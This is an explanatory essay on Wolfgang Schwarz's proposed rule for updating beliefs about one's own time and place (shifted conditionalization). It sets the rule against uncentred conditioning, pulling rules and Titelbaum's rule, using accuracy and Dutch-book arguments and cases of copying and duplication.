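# Wolfgang Schwarz on how beliefs about one's own time and place should change

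## Why the standard rule fails for beliefs about the present time and place

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about one's own position in the world, such as what day it is, where one is, or which of several people one is. Many of them become false because time passes. Someone who believes on Sunday that it is Sunday should no longer believe it on Monday, even if nothing surprising happened overnight. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats degrees of belief as probabilities, has a standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but that rule cannot produce this change. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, has proposed a replacement and applied it to ordinary agents, agents who split into copies, and agents who lose their memories.

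### Credences, centred worlds and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences obey the laws of probability. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has credence 1/2 that it will land heads, and therefore credence 1/2 that it will not.

On the traditional view, credences attach to claims about the universe as a whole, such as the claim that Napoleon died on St Helena. Such a claim has the same truth value for everyone at every time. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that these claims are not enough. His best-known case, detailed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), concerns two gods who know every fact about their universe. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws manna; the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and no further fact about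 the universe could help, since they already know them all.

Lewis's remedy was to include the believer's own position in the objects of belief. A centred world is a possible universe with an individual and a time marked in it as "you are here". A centred proposition is a set of centred worlds. "It is Monday", for instance, is the set of all centred worlds whose marked time falls on a Monday. An uncentred proposition contains either all the centred worlds that share a universe or none of them.

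The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, is a diachronic norm, meaning a requirement on how beliefs at one time should relate to beliefs at another. If P₁ is the agent's old credence function and E is everything the agent then learns, the new credence in any proposition A should be the old credence in A given E:

P₂(A) = P₁(A | E) = P₁(A & E) / P₁(E), provided P₁(E) is above 0.

Bradley (2013), in *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, gives a simple example of the standard rule. If someone's credence in rain given a thunderclap is 0.9, their credence in rain should be 0.9 when they hear a thunderclap.

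Two kinds of argument support rules like this. One uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look acceptable given the agent's credences when the bet is offered, but that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains. When the bets are offered at different times, a Dutch book can test how the agent revises credences.

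The other kind of argument is based on expected accuracy, which is how close a credence is likely to come to the truth, judged by the agent's earlier credences. A common measure of error is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. For an agent who gives rain a credence of 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 for staying at 0.7 and 0.25 for jumping to 0.9 without new evidence, so the jump is a bad idea judged by the agent's current credence.

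### Stuck on Sunday

Suppose Ada is certain on Sunday evening that it is Sunday, so her credence in "it is Monday" is 0. Whatever evidence E she gets overnight, her credence in "it is Monday, and E" is also 0. That credence is the numerator in the formula, so conditionalizing can never raise her credence that it is Monday above 0. If E is "it is Monday", the denominator is also 0 and the formula is undefined.

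Conditionalization does little better if she is uncertain what day it is. Suppose she gives 0.9 to Sunday and 0.1 to Monday, then sleeps through one night in a windowless room and wakes with no new clue about the date. Conditionalization leaves her at 0.9 for Sunday, but she should now be at 0.9 for Monday. In *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2015) explains that the rule fails because her old credences concerned her old position and her new evidence concerns her new one. The rule would be safe only if she had reason to think the two positions agree in the relevant respects.

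Lewis wrote that very little changes when centred worlds replace ordinary ones. But Bradley notes that Lewis was discussing decision theory and said nothing explicit about how evidence should change beliefs.

*Diachronic Norms for Self-Locating Beliefs* (Schwarz 2017) distinguishes three responses to this problem. Some philosophers insist that the objects of belief are uncentred, so conditionalization never applies to a proposition whose truth-value changes. Others accept centred beliefs but deny that diachronic norms govern them. The third response is to replace the rule. Schwarz does this in *Changing minds in a changing world*, with a rule that combines conditioning on the evidence with moving each possibility forward to the next point where information arrives.

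In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz reports that, judging from his discussions, most philosophers seem to be evidentialists, who deny the norms and think that credences should match one's present evidence whatever one believed before. He replies that if "evidence" means present sensory input, people would have to suspend most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. Evidentialists must therefore mean something else by "evidence", and he complains that they rarely explain what.

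### The case for eternal beliefs

The view that objects of belief must be uncentred starts from the good observation that people don't change their minds just because midnight passes. Someone who says "today is Monday" on the 6th and "yesterday was Monday" on the 7th seems to have kept the same belief. Yet on Lewis's account the two sentences express different beliefs, and Bradley objects that nothing in the account makes them any more alike than "snow is white" and "London is in England".

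Bradley's alternative, which he takes from the philosopher John Perry, gives each belief two components. The content is an eternal fact, such as that a particular day is a Monday. The role is how the believer grasps that content, as a fact about "today" or about "yesterday". When midnight passes, the role changes, a process Bradley calls mutation, but the content stays the same. Conditionalization, the standard rule, still governs contents, while mutation accounts for how passing time affects roles. Bradley admits that this works only if mutation never alters the credence in a content. He had defended a similar claim in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (2011), arguing that for an important range of cases acquiring a temporal belief should not change eternal beliefs.

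The point about midnight counts against a theory on which old beliefs vanish and unrelated ones appear, but much less against one with a rule that turns "today is Monday" into "yesterday was Monday". Bradley allows that Lewis's account could be extended in that way, though this would make it less simple. Bradley's own account also needs a new rule, for the roles, and the roles matter to confirmation. In *When centering matters*, Schwarz replies to this sort of view that calling something a "mode of presentation" makes no difference. When I get evidence that the trousers on fire are mine, my credence goes up in something more than an uncentred proposition. Whatever we call that thing, my credence in it still comes in degrees and responds to evidence, and conditionalization still gets it wrong.

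A purer version of the view does not use roles. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that all information is about the objective world. Schwarz argues against him in *Stalnaker on self-location II* with an example about action. Two people want to meet, and both know that to do so one of them must turn left and the other right. They have all the same uncentred beliefs and desires, yet they rightly do different things. Lewis's centred contents readily explain the difference, because each person locates themselves at a different place in the same universe.

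Schwarz (2026) also argues, in *Integrating centred information*, that sensory information is itself centred. He can see that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not who he is or what the date is. If he had forgotten either, staring at the wall would not help, because photoreceptors respond in the same way wherever and whenever light strikes them. Bradley can still say that the wall-belief has an eternal content under a "here and now" role, but that content now looks derived, since one has to work it out from evidence that lacks it. Schwarz also does not think the brain should simply conditionalize on the raw signal. Someone holding a pencil close to their face learns that it is 5 cm in front of their eyes, and the brain has to combine signals from two eyes and two ears, which are in different places.

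### Uncentred conditioning

If we cannot do without centred beliefs, the least disruptive repair is to keep conditionalization for claims about the universe and add a separate step for locating oneself. Schwarz calls this approach uncentred conditioning. *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* describes it as the most popular answer in philosophy and finds versions of it in work by Joseph Halpern, Christopher Meacham, Michael Titelbaum and Rachael Briggs, among others.

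Under this procedure, Ada ignores her old beliefs about where and when she is and keeps only her credences about what the universe is like. When she receives evidence E, she conditionalizes on its uncentred part, the claim that E is true at some place and time. In each universe this doesn't rule out, she then locates herself at the point where E is true. In the simplest case there is exactly one such point per universe; versions of the procedure differ on what to do when there are several. The procedure works when Ada wakes on Monday. She hears the radio announce the date, her opinions about the universe barely change, and she locates herself at the point in her life when she hears that announcement.

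It also looks sensible. If the evidence fixes Ada's location in every universe she considers possible, the only open question is which universe she is in, and seemingly only evidence about universes could bear on that.

Schwarz uses an example from physics to show that this is a mistake. According to the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results produces all of them, each on its own branch of the universe with its own successor of the observer. Ada is about to make a measurement with two possible results, M and T. She gives credence 1/2 to the Everett interpretation, 1/4 to a universe in which only M happens, and 1/4 to a universe in which only T happens.

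She looks and sees M. The uncentred part of her evidence is that M occurs somewhere. This rules out only the universe where T is the sole outcome, since an Everett universe also contains an M branch. Her credence in Everett therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3 (1/2 divided by 3/4). Seeing T would have ruled out the universe with only M instead, and her credence would also have risen to 2/3. If she repeats the experiment under the same assumptions, her credence rises to 4/5, then to 8/9, and exceeds 99.9 per cent after ten measurements. Since this happens whatever the results, she could have predicted it before switching on the apparatus.

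She can lose money because her change in credence is predictable. Before the measurement, her credence in Everett is 1/2, so she regards as fair a bet that pays her $3 if Everett is false and costs her $3 if it is true. Afterwards her credence is 2/3, so she regards as fair a bet that pays her $2 if Everett is true and costs her $4 if it is false. If she takes both bets, she loses $1 whether Everett is true ($2 − $3) or false ($3 − $4).

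Staying at 1/2 is also more accurate in expectation. Judged by her credence before the measurement, her expected squared error on Everett is 0.25 if she stays at 1/2 and about 0.28 if she moves to 2/3 regardless of the result.

Schwarz concedes that the betting argument depends on how the bets are counted. In an Everett universe Ada has two successors, and both accept the later bet. The bets along a single branch add up to a $1 loss, but across both branches they lose $3 and win $4, for a net gain of $1. Someone who thinks that all the successors' winnings should be added together can therefore reject this Dutch book.

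The same problem arises without copying. In his post on Dutch books, Schwarz gives the same credences to three ordinary universes. Put in terms of coloured lights, Ada will shortly see either a red light or a blue one. In the first universe (credence 1/2), one person sees red and somebody else sees blue. In the second (1/4) there is only a red light, and in the third (1/4) only a blue one. Seeing red eliminates the third universe and seeing blue eliminates the second, so her credence in the first rises to 2/3 in either case. She loses a dollar on the same two bets, and since she is now the only bettor, there is no second pot to add.

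Briggs had published a proof that a rule of this type is immune to Dutch books. The proof converts any Dutch book against Ada into one against an imaginary agent who has only uncentred beliefs and conditionalizes on uncentred evidence. By an older theorem, no such agent can be Dutch-booked. Schwarz finds the error in the conversion. The theorem requires that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. "I see red" and "I see blue" do, but their uncentred parts, "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue", are both true in the first universe. The theorem therefore does not apply to the imaginary agent, and the proof fails. Schwarz notes that Titelbaum's version of the rule may escape the Everett example because it also permits conditionalizing on centred propositions that are certain not to change their truth-value.

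Centred evidence matters even when Ada knows where she is in each universe. When she sees M, she learns that she is looking at an M, which excludes the T branch of an Everett universe as well as the universe with only T. If her credence in Everett divides evenly over the two branches, 1/4 remains on the M branch and 1/4 on the universe with only M, so her credence in Everett stays at 1/2. The uncentred evidence that M occurs can't exclude the T branch, because M is certain to occur in an Everett universe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves had already observed in 2007 that credences about the universe should not always follow the uncentred evidence.

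Schwarz uses an example about thunder to show that the effect does not depend on quantum mechanics. Suppose one theory says that it thunders exactly once around now, and another says that it thunders all the time. Thunder now favours the second theory, although both theories entail that it thunders at some point.

Another of Schwarz's weather cases raises a problem for the other half of the procedure, discarding old beliefs about one's location. One theory says that it rains on Sunday and stays dry on Monday, and a rival theory says the reverse. Ada is sure that it is Sunday, opens the blinds and sees rain. She should clearly now favour the theory on which Sunday is wet. Under uncentred conditioning, however, she learns only that it rains on one of the days. Both theories entail this, so if she began undecided between them, she remains undecided. She must then conclude that it is Sunday if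 the first theory is true and Monday if its rival is, so she now has credence 1/2 that it is Monday, though she was sure it was Sunday before she looked outside.

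## Schwarz's rule: shift each possibility forward, then condition on the evidence

Ada lost track of the date because she discarded her belief that it was Sunday before she looked outside. Schwarz's rule keeps that belief and adjusts it for the time that has passed. A centred world includes a whole history, so each possibility Ada takes seriously determines what is happening to her now and what will happen next. The rule moves her credence in each possibility forward to the next point where she gets information. She then conditions on what she sees.

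In the rain case, Ada starts with two possibilities, a wet Sunday and a dry Sunday, and gives each a probability of 1/2. A moment later it is still Sunday in both. Seeing rain eliminates the dry Sunday, so she ends up certain that it is Sunday and that the theory predicting a wet Sunday is true.

### The two steps

The successor of a centred world is the next point at which the person at its centre receives information. Schwarz gives an example with three centred worlds, each with one successor, in which the agent has credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Shifting moves each world's credence to its successor. The agent then conditions on the new evidence in the usual way. If the evidence fits all three successors, the credences stay the same. If it rules out the third, the other two keep their 5:4 ratio and rise to 5/9 and 4/9.

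A single formula covers both steps. Let A⁺ be the proposition that A will be true at the successor. When the agent learns E, her new credence in A should be

P₂(A) = P₁(A⁺ | E⁺), provided P₁(E⁺) is above 0.

The rule, usually called shifted conditionalization, sets her new credence in A to her old credence that A would be true when information next arrived, given that this information would be E. Before her night in the windowless room, Ada gave 0.9 to Sunday and 0.1 to Monday. Her credence that it would be Monday when she woke was therefore 0.9, so her credence in Monday once she wakes is also 0.9.

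The size of the shift depends on what she expected, not on how much time went by. If she falls asleep unsure whether she will wake before or after midnight, she should wake up unsure whether midnight has passed, however long she slept.

The successor has to be the next point where relevant information arrives. If Ada learned something important at noon, her beliefs at one o'clock should reflect it, but a rule that jumped straight from eleven to one would leave it out. She can't always fix this by adding the noon evidence to her evidence at one, since "the bell is ringing now" may be false by then. Schwarz allows a jump over any stretch in which nothing relevant happens, such as a dreamless night.

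Christopher Meacham reached the same rule in *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010) and called it predecessor conditionalization. He states it from the later self's perspective. If the person I was a moment ago believed something would be true of his successor, I should believe it is true of me. In one of his examples, a woman watching an accurate clock is sure that Mount St Helens will erupt either now or a moment from now, and thinks the two equally likely, so her credence that it has erupted is 1/2. When the clock moves on, that credence should rise to 1, although she has seen nothing of the volcano.

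In another example, a fair coin is tossed and the subject dies if it lands tails. The tails possibilities therefore have no successor. If she is alive to update her beliefs, the formula makes her certain of heads. It needs no special rule for evidence of one's own survival.

Schwarz points out that engineers and computer scientists used something like this procedure long before philosophers rediscovered it. For example, a program that tracks a robot can shift its estimate of the robot's position to account for the last movement, then correct the estimate with the latest sensor reading.

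### The argument from accuracy

The examples make the rule look sensible, and Schwarz also gives a general argument for it. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) adapts a proof that Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave for ordinary conditionalization. The proof compares plans for updating. A plan assigns a new set of credences to each piece of evidence the agent might receive, so it gives the same credences in any two situations where the evidence is the same.

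Greaves and Wallace evaluate a plan by averaging the accuracy it would have in each world, giving more weight to worlds in which the agent has more credence. If they counted only its accuracy in the actual world, the best plan would be to become certain of that world regardless of the evidence, and an agent who did so would be lucky rather than rational.

When time passes, however, this standard compares Monday's beliefs with Sunday's facts. Schwarz instead measures the accuracy of the new credences at the successor, since that is where the agent will hold them. Take Ada in the windowless room again, and let x be her credence on waking that it is Monday. Judged from the evening before, her expected squared error is

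0.9(1 − x)² + 0.1x².

Conditionalization leaves her credence at x = 0.1, with an expected error of 0.73. The shifted credence of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.09, the lowest for any value of x.

The general proof assumes that each centred world has exactly one successor and that no two centred worlds share a successor. It assumes that the agent will receive exactly one item of evidence from a fixed, finite list of possibilities. The accuracy measure must also be strictly proper, as squared error is. This means that when expected accuracy is calculated from any set of credences, those credences score higher than any alternative.

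Each world has exactly one successor, and no two worlds share one, so we can move every world's credence to its successor and the total will still be 1. A plan's expected future accuracy is then its ordinary expected accuracy calculated with these shifted credences. The successors can be grouped by the evidence the agent would receive there. She can't tell apart the worlds within a group, so her plan must give the same new credences in all of them. Because the accuracy measure is strictly proper, the best choice for each group is the shifted credences conditional on that group's evidence. The choice for one group doesn't affect the score in any other, so the best overall plan, shifted conditionalization, makes this choice for every group.

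The rule includes the shift because the argument measures accuracy at the successor, and conditioning then follows mathematically. Someone who accepts the older argument for conditionalization has little reason to object to measuring accuracy there, because it would be odd to mark down Monday's beliefs for failing to match Sunday. Schwarz concedes that the theorem alone doesn't show that anyone ought to follow the rule. A critic could dispute which plans are available, point out that the choice of plan might change the world, or simply deny that rationality constrains how beliefs evolve.

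### The argument from betting

Ada can also lose money if she sticks with conditionalization. On the evening before her night in the windowless room, she buys a ticket that pays $1 if it is Monday when she wakes. She pays 90 cents, a fair price given her credences. When she wakes, conditionalization leaves her with credence 0.1 that it is Monday, so she sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is Monday. The payouts cancel whatever day it is, so she loses 80 cents.

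This can't happen to someone who follows Schwarz's rule. In his 2015 paper, Schwarz shows why by turning later bets into earlier ones. Suppose a bookmaker plans to offer Ada a bet on A if she learns E. Under the rule, her credence in A will then equal her present credence in A⁺ given E⁺. She will therefore accept the later bet only if she would now accept a bet on A⁺ at the same stakes that is void unless E⁺ is true. The two bets always pay the same. So if a set of bets offered over time guaranteed her a loss, replacing the later ones in this way would produce a set that she would accept all at once and that still guaranteed a loss. But John Kemeny proved in 1955 that no such finite set exists for someone whose credences obey the laws of probability.

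Schwarz reports that he proved the other half in *Changing minds in a changing world*, namely that every systematic alternative to the rule is open to a Dutch book. According to his post on Dutch books, that argument uses bets on centred propositions, like Ada's tickets. Looking back on both halves in *Dynamic rationality*, he says that, under the usual idealizations, agents are safe from Dutch books spread over time if and only if they follow the rule.

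The rule also prevents the predictable rise in confidence that made uncentred conditioning unacceptable. If Ada is certain that a proposition won't change its truth-value, her present credence in it is a weighted average of the credences she might have after each possible piece of evidence. An average can't be lower than all the numbers in it, so her credence can't rise in every case.

### Shifting by the time that seems to have passed

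Another way to update beliefs about time after waking up is to estimate how much time has passed and move one's old beliefs forward by that amount. If the estimate is uncertain, the old credence in each possibility is divided among several later times, in proportion to how likely each interval now seems. One then conditions on the new evidence. In *Belief update*, Schwarz calls this a "pulling" account, because the later state determines the shift. His own account is a "pushing" one, in which each earlier possibility has its own next point.

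He tests them with a medical case. Before doctors put you into a coma, you are 90 per cent confident that it will last a week and 10 per cent confident that it will last a day. You also know that you will wake up feeling that only a day or two has passed, however long the coma lasts. When you wake, your sense of time gives a weight of 0.9 to one day and 0.01 to a week.

Under a pulling rule, only 1% of your 0.9 credence in a week's coma, or 0.009, moves to the point where you wake up after a week. Most of the rest moves to times when you would still be unconscious, and you rule those out because you are awake. Of your 0.1 credence in a day's coma, 90%, or 0.09, moves to the point where you wake up after a day. After rescaling the credences to add up to 1, you have about 0.09 credence in the week's coma and 0.91 in the day's. You are now confident that the coma was short because of a feeling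 you knew you would have in either case.

Schwarz's rule moves the 0.9 to waking after a week and the 0.1 to waking after a day. The feeling was certain to occur in both cases, so conditioning on it leaves you 90 per cent confident that a week has passed. One's sense of time can still count as ordinary evidence under the rule. If the feeling were twice as likely after a day as after a week, conditioning on it would lower your credence in the week to about 0.82.

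A defender of pulling might reply that you should correct your sense of time before applying the rule, but this counts your original opinion twice. You know your sense of time is unreliable after a coma, so your corrected estimate on waking would be 0.9 for a week and 0.1 for a day. The rule then multiplies these by your original probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the week and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the day, and so makes you almost 99 per cent confident of the week. To end up at 0.9, you would have to give the two intervals equal weight on waking, which doesn't match how long the coma feels or how long you believe it lasted.

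A pulling rule applies the same estimate of elapsed time to every possibility, although the right interval is a week in some and a day in others. Any other account that does this also faces the coma problem.

Sarah Moss's account treats updating as a kind of communication, in which people start from the earlier opinions they recall and then adjust for what they have learned since. Whether it handles the coma case depends on what the earlier self communicates. If the message includes "I will probably be out for a week", and the later self uses it to work out the date, the answer can be 0.9. If she relies on how much time seems to have passed, the problem returns.

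Schwarz suspects that pulling rules owe much of their appeal to the idea that my old credences are like those of an expert whose opinions I want to adopt. With another person, I need separate information about how we are related. If the expert believes that it is raining where she is, I can't tell from this whether it is raining here until I know where she is. My own evidence may also conflict with her view of where I am, and then I can't defer to her completely. Schwarz argues that updating my own beliefs is easier because an update rule already connects each stage of myself with the next, so I don't have to discover how they are related.

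### Titelbaum's rule

The philosopher Michael Titelbaum's rule handles the coma case well because it doesn't rely on an estimate of elapsed time. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008), Titelbaum agrees with Schwarz that purely self-locating information can rationally change credences about the universe. His framework represents an agent by the claims she is certain of at each time, and it restricts conditionalization to avoid problems with claims whose truth depends on context.

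Schwarz, in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, restates the rule in a form close to his own. First find a description Z that picks out the same time whenever one uses it, and that the agent is now certain picks out the present. Then

P₂(A) = P₁(A at Z | E at Z).

If you doze off during a talk at 2:30 and wake to see that it is 2:50, Z can be "2:50". Your new credence that the talk will run over equals your 2:30 credence that it would, conditional on what you now see happening at 2:50. Schwarz's rule gives the same result. In the coma case, Z can be "the time when I wake from the coma", and your credence in a week stays at 0.9.

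The rules differ when Z might be far in the future. For example, a theory might say that you will have every humanly possible experience exactly once in your life. Tomorrow morning you have some experience E, and you take Z to be "the time when I have E". The theory guarantees that E happens at some point. If your credence in the theory began at 1/2, and you thought E had only a 1/10 chance of ever happening if the theory was false, Titelbaum's rule raises your credence to about 0.91. Any other experience would have supported the theory in the same way, so your confidence rises every day. Schwarz's rule depends only on whether E comes next, so your credence stays where it was as long as the theory doesn't make E more likely to come next than its rivals do.

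This is the same fault that uncentred conditioning had with repeated measurements, but it depends on the choice of Z. Someone with a clock could use "9 a.m. tomorrow" instead, and her confidence in the theory would not rise. The formula, as Schwarz states it, allows both descriptions even though they lead to different credences. Titelbaum's full framework also has a principle for relating models of the same story in different languages, so the example is a clearer objection to the formula than to the framework.

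Schwarz thinks the fault comes from looking too far ahead. He compares Titelbaum's rule with principles that spread credence evenly over every place in the universe that fits one's present evidence. Suppose you know on Friday that many brains in vats in a distant galaxy believe it is Saturday. You can be certain on Friday that you are on Earth, but such a principle would require you to give up that certainty on Saturday, even though nothing had happened to undermine it. Under Titelbaum's rule, the agent considers only her own future, but she can still lose good information about where she is.

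His other complaint is that the rule often can't be used. It needs a description that the agent is certain applies to the present, and Schwarz thinks a rational agent should never rule out a future moment that would feel exactly like this one. He also claimed that the rule gives contradictory answers about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, but accepted Titelbaum's correction on that point.

### Titelbaum's objections

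In a comment on the same post, Titelbaum objected that Schwarz's approach seems to require people to track time perfectly. Suppose A⁺ means "A will be true in five minutes". Someone who is certain that it is noon enters a sensory deprivation tank, where she can't tell how quickly time is passing. At 12:05 she would have to be certain that it was 12:05, which Titelbaum called "crazy".

He anticipated the reply that A⁺ is about the next arrival of information, not a fixed interval. One of Meacham's examples shows how this reading helps. A woman looks away from an accurate clock, unsure when her next piece of evidence will come, with credence 1/2 that it will come at a particular time. When it comes at that time and contains no clue about the hour, her credence that it is that time is 1/2, so the rule allows for her having lost track of time.

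The reply works because she was unsure how long the gap would be. If she were certain that information reached her exactly once a second, the rule would have her count the seconds in the tank without a mistake. The rule's results therefore depend heavily on what counts as the "next point", and Titelbaum's other objection was that he didn't understand this phrase.

In his 2015 paper, Schwarz answers that the phrase need not have a clear meaning in advance. Any model of belief change has to represent the agent's history as a series of points at which evidence arrives, and the model thereby determines what comes next. He adds that the mathematics can also handle a continuous stream of evidence, though the formulas become more complicated.

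That is a fair answer when different reasonable models agree, as they do for someone who goes to bed and wakes up. But it leaves open what makes a later point the successor of an earlier one. In a comment under his 2008 post *How to change one's mind*, Schwarz admitted that "successor" is a placeholder. One could work backwards from judgements about good and bad changes of belief, but his own judgements were unclear in many of the relevant cases, and he would have preferred a principled reason for choosing one notion over another. Meacham is drawn both to ordinary personal identity and to something like natural psychological progression, but commits to neither.

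## Agents that are copied

So far, each centred world has had at most one successor. In his 2015 paper, Schwarz asks how beliefs should change when there are several. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight, while he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and send a signal to Monday, where another machine will rebuild him from local matter. If a fair coin lands tails, the signal will also go to Tuesday, and a second Fred will wake up there. If it lands heads, the only Fred to wake up will be the one on Monday. Fred knows all this before he goes to sleep. When someone wakes up with Fred's memories, how confident should he be that the coin landed heads, and how confident should he be that he is on Monday?

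Schwarz thinks we don't have to decide first whether the people who wake up are really Fred. Even if Fred dies in the machine and new people take his place, we can still ask how their beliefs should relate to his. Schwarz suggests imagining that you are designing intelligent amoebae that regularly divide. You would want each new amoeba to make the best use of what its parent had learned, and you could work out how it should do that without deciding which of the new amoebae, if either, is the parent.

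### Dividing credence among successors

The original rule moves all of a centred world's credence to its successor. Fred gives heads and tails credence 1/2 each. Heads has one successor, which gets 1/2. Tails has two, and if each gets the full 1/2, the credences add up to 3/2.

Meacham's remedy was to scale the credences down within each universe, so that each universe keeps the credence it had before. This works for Fred, but Schwarz found a case where it fails. Suppose your universe contains three people you might be, on planets X, Y and Z, and you give each 1/3. The person on Y is about to learn that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. The person on X will split in two, and one successor will learn that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. Scaling gives each of the four successors 1/4, so your credence that you are on X rises to 1/2. It stays there when you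 learn the day, because each day fits one successor on X and one elsewhere. You therefore become more confident that you are on X whatever you learn, which is the same fault that uncentred conditioning had.

Schwarz instead divides each world's credence among its successors, since "you can't bequeath more than you own". If the split is even, each successor on X gets 1/6. When you learn it is Monday, your credence in X is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3), which is still 1/3.

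The split can also be uneven. Let τ(v, w) be the share of v's credence that goes to w, where the shares from each v add up to 1. The shifted credence in w is then

P⁺(w) = Σ P₁(v) · τ(v, w),

where the sum runs over all centred worlds v in the same universe. The agent conditions on the new evidence as before, so P₂(A) = P⁺(A | E).

Schwarz calls the shares transition probabilities. They express how credence ought to spread, and are neither degrees of belief nor physical chances. He allows that several ways of spreading credence may be acceptable, and he finds an even split plausible for Fred. In many-worlds quantum mechanics, the shares should match the weights the theory gives to the branches. If you give equal credence to two hypotheses, one on which a result has weight 0.2 and one on which it has weight 0.6, shifting gives credence 0.1 to the result together with the low weight and 0.3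 to the result together with the high weight. Seeing the result then raises your credence in the high weight from 0.5 to 0.75, as it would if the weights were chances. Schwarz leaves it to defenders of the theory to explain why the shares should match the weights, and he is sceptical of their answers so far.

With an even split, Fred's successors should wake up with credence 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday. Their total credence in Monday is then 3/4. If one of them learns that it is Monday, his credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 (1/2 divided by 3/4).

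This has an odd consequence if Tuesday is so much farther away that Fred's successor on Monday can toss the coin himself. He knows that he is on Monday, because only the successor there gets to toss it. He should therefore be 2/3 confident that a fair coin he is about to toss will land heads. Schwarz accepts that rational credence departs from known chance in this case. Anyone who agrees that Fred should wake up undecided about the coin will find this result hard to avoid. To stay at 1/2 after learning where he is, he would have to wake up already certain that he is on Monday, or not condition on what he learns.

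Some philosophers think that Fred can be unsure where he will wake up even if he knows that he will wake up on both moons. According to a theory of Lewis's, two people share Fred's body before the split, one bound for each moon, and Fred can wonder which of them he is. Schwarz thinks Fred isn't missing any information and so has nothing to be unsure about, but the result is the same on either view. If we divide the tails possibility into a Monday-bound Fred and a Tuesday-bound Fred, with probability 1/4 each, every possibility has a single successor, and the original rule again gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

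### Averaging or adding up

Describing the case this way also lets Schwarz reuse his arguments from accuracy and betting, because each branch gets its own score. But someone could object that when Fred has two successors, there are two sets of beliefs to get right. In his 2025 paper on Sleeping Beauty, Schwarz compares two ways of combining their accuracy. Suppose a world w has n successors, and V₁ to Vₙ measure the accuracy of the new credences at each of them. We can average these scores or add them up:

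average: Σ P₁(w) · (V₁ + … + Vₙ) / n

total: Σ P₁(w) · (V₁ + … + Vₙ)

Whether we average or add up the successors' errors changes what Fred should believe. Let x be his successors' credence in tails when they wake up. If we average, the expected squared error is ½x² + ½(1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1/2. If we add up, the error in the tails case counts twice, giving ½x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 2/3.

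Schwarz admits that accuracy can't settle the matter, since the dispute is about how to measure it. One of his reasons for averaging is that adding up would make people ever more confident in the many-worlds theory merely because that theory implies more successors. Another is a principle called Reflection, which requires your present credence in a claim about the universe to equal the credence you expect to have later. If Fred expects his successors to be perfectly rational and to have credence 2/3 in tails, it is strange for him to keep a credence of 1/2 now.

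He also objects that totals depend on whether accuracy scores are positive or negative. If they are positive, splitting into many people with very inaccurate beliefs can have a higher total than remaining one person with accurate beliefs, and if they are negative, remaining one badly mistaken person can have a higher total than splitting into many well-informed people. This objection is weaker than the one from Reflection, because someone could use totals to choose between credences when the number of successors is fixed without using them to decide whether to split.

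Betting raises the same question. On Sunday, Fred should accept a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses $9 on heads. His successors, still unsure about the coin, should accept one that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the two bets lose $1 overall. If it lands tails, two successors take the later bet and the total loss is $4. So if we add up everyone's winnings, there is a Dutch book against Schwarz's rule.

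Schwarz points out that these bets are only about the coin, so they would count equally against ordinary conditionalization. He compares Fred and his successors to three gamblers, one who backs tails and two who back heads, each taking a bet that is good for them. Suppose a group includes the tails-backer, plus one heads-backer if the coin lands heads or both if it lands tails. The group is certain to lose money, although none of its members bet badly. This reply is good if each successor cares only about their own winnings, but weaker if Fred wants them to do well as a team.

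In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes also defends averaging, although he rejects diachronic norms. He argues that if you want your present beliefs to be accurate but don't know which of several people you are, you should average over the people you might be. He also criticizes a version of adding up that counts only your own beliefs at different times. On that version, your credence in the result of a coin toss could depend on whether a person who wakes up later would be you, so reading about personal identity could change your opinion about the coin.

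### Building a copy of your own brain

Schwarz thinks Fred's evidence on waking arguably also supports heads to degree 1/2, so Fred's case doesn't clearly divide him from evidentialists. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) looks for cases where he and evidentialists disagree. In one, Vat, you decide on Monday to build a duplicate of your brain and keep it in a vat. You are confident that you aren't a brain in a vat. On Friday you finish the duplicate and switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, and is just as inclined to say that it is an ordinary person.

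Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are an ordinary person. There is a simple evidentialist argument that you should now be unsure which one you are. You know that there are two such brains and that you have one of them. Since they are alike on the inside, any evidence that fits one also fits the other. Evidence that fits two locations in the same universe supports them equally, so your credence that you are an ordinary person should fall to about 1/2.

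Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends the evidentialist answer in a similar case. Dr Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force telling him that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is reading the same message, and they will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender. Elga argues that Dr Evil should be equally confident that he is Dr Evil and that he is the duplicate, so he should surrender. Schwarz thinks he should remain confident that he is Dr Evil.

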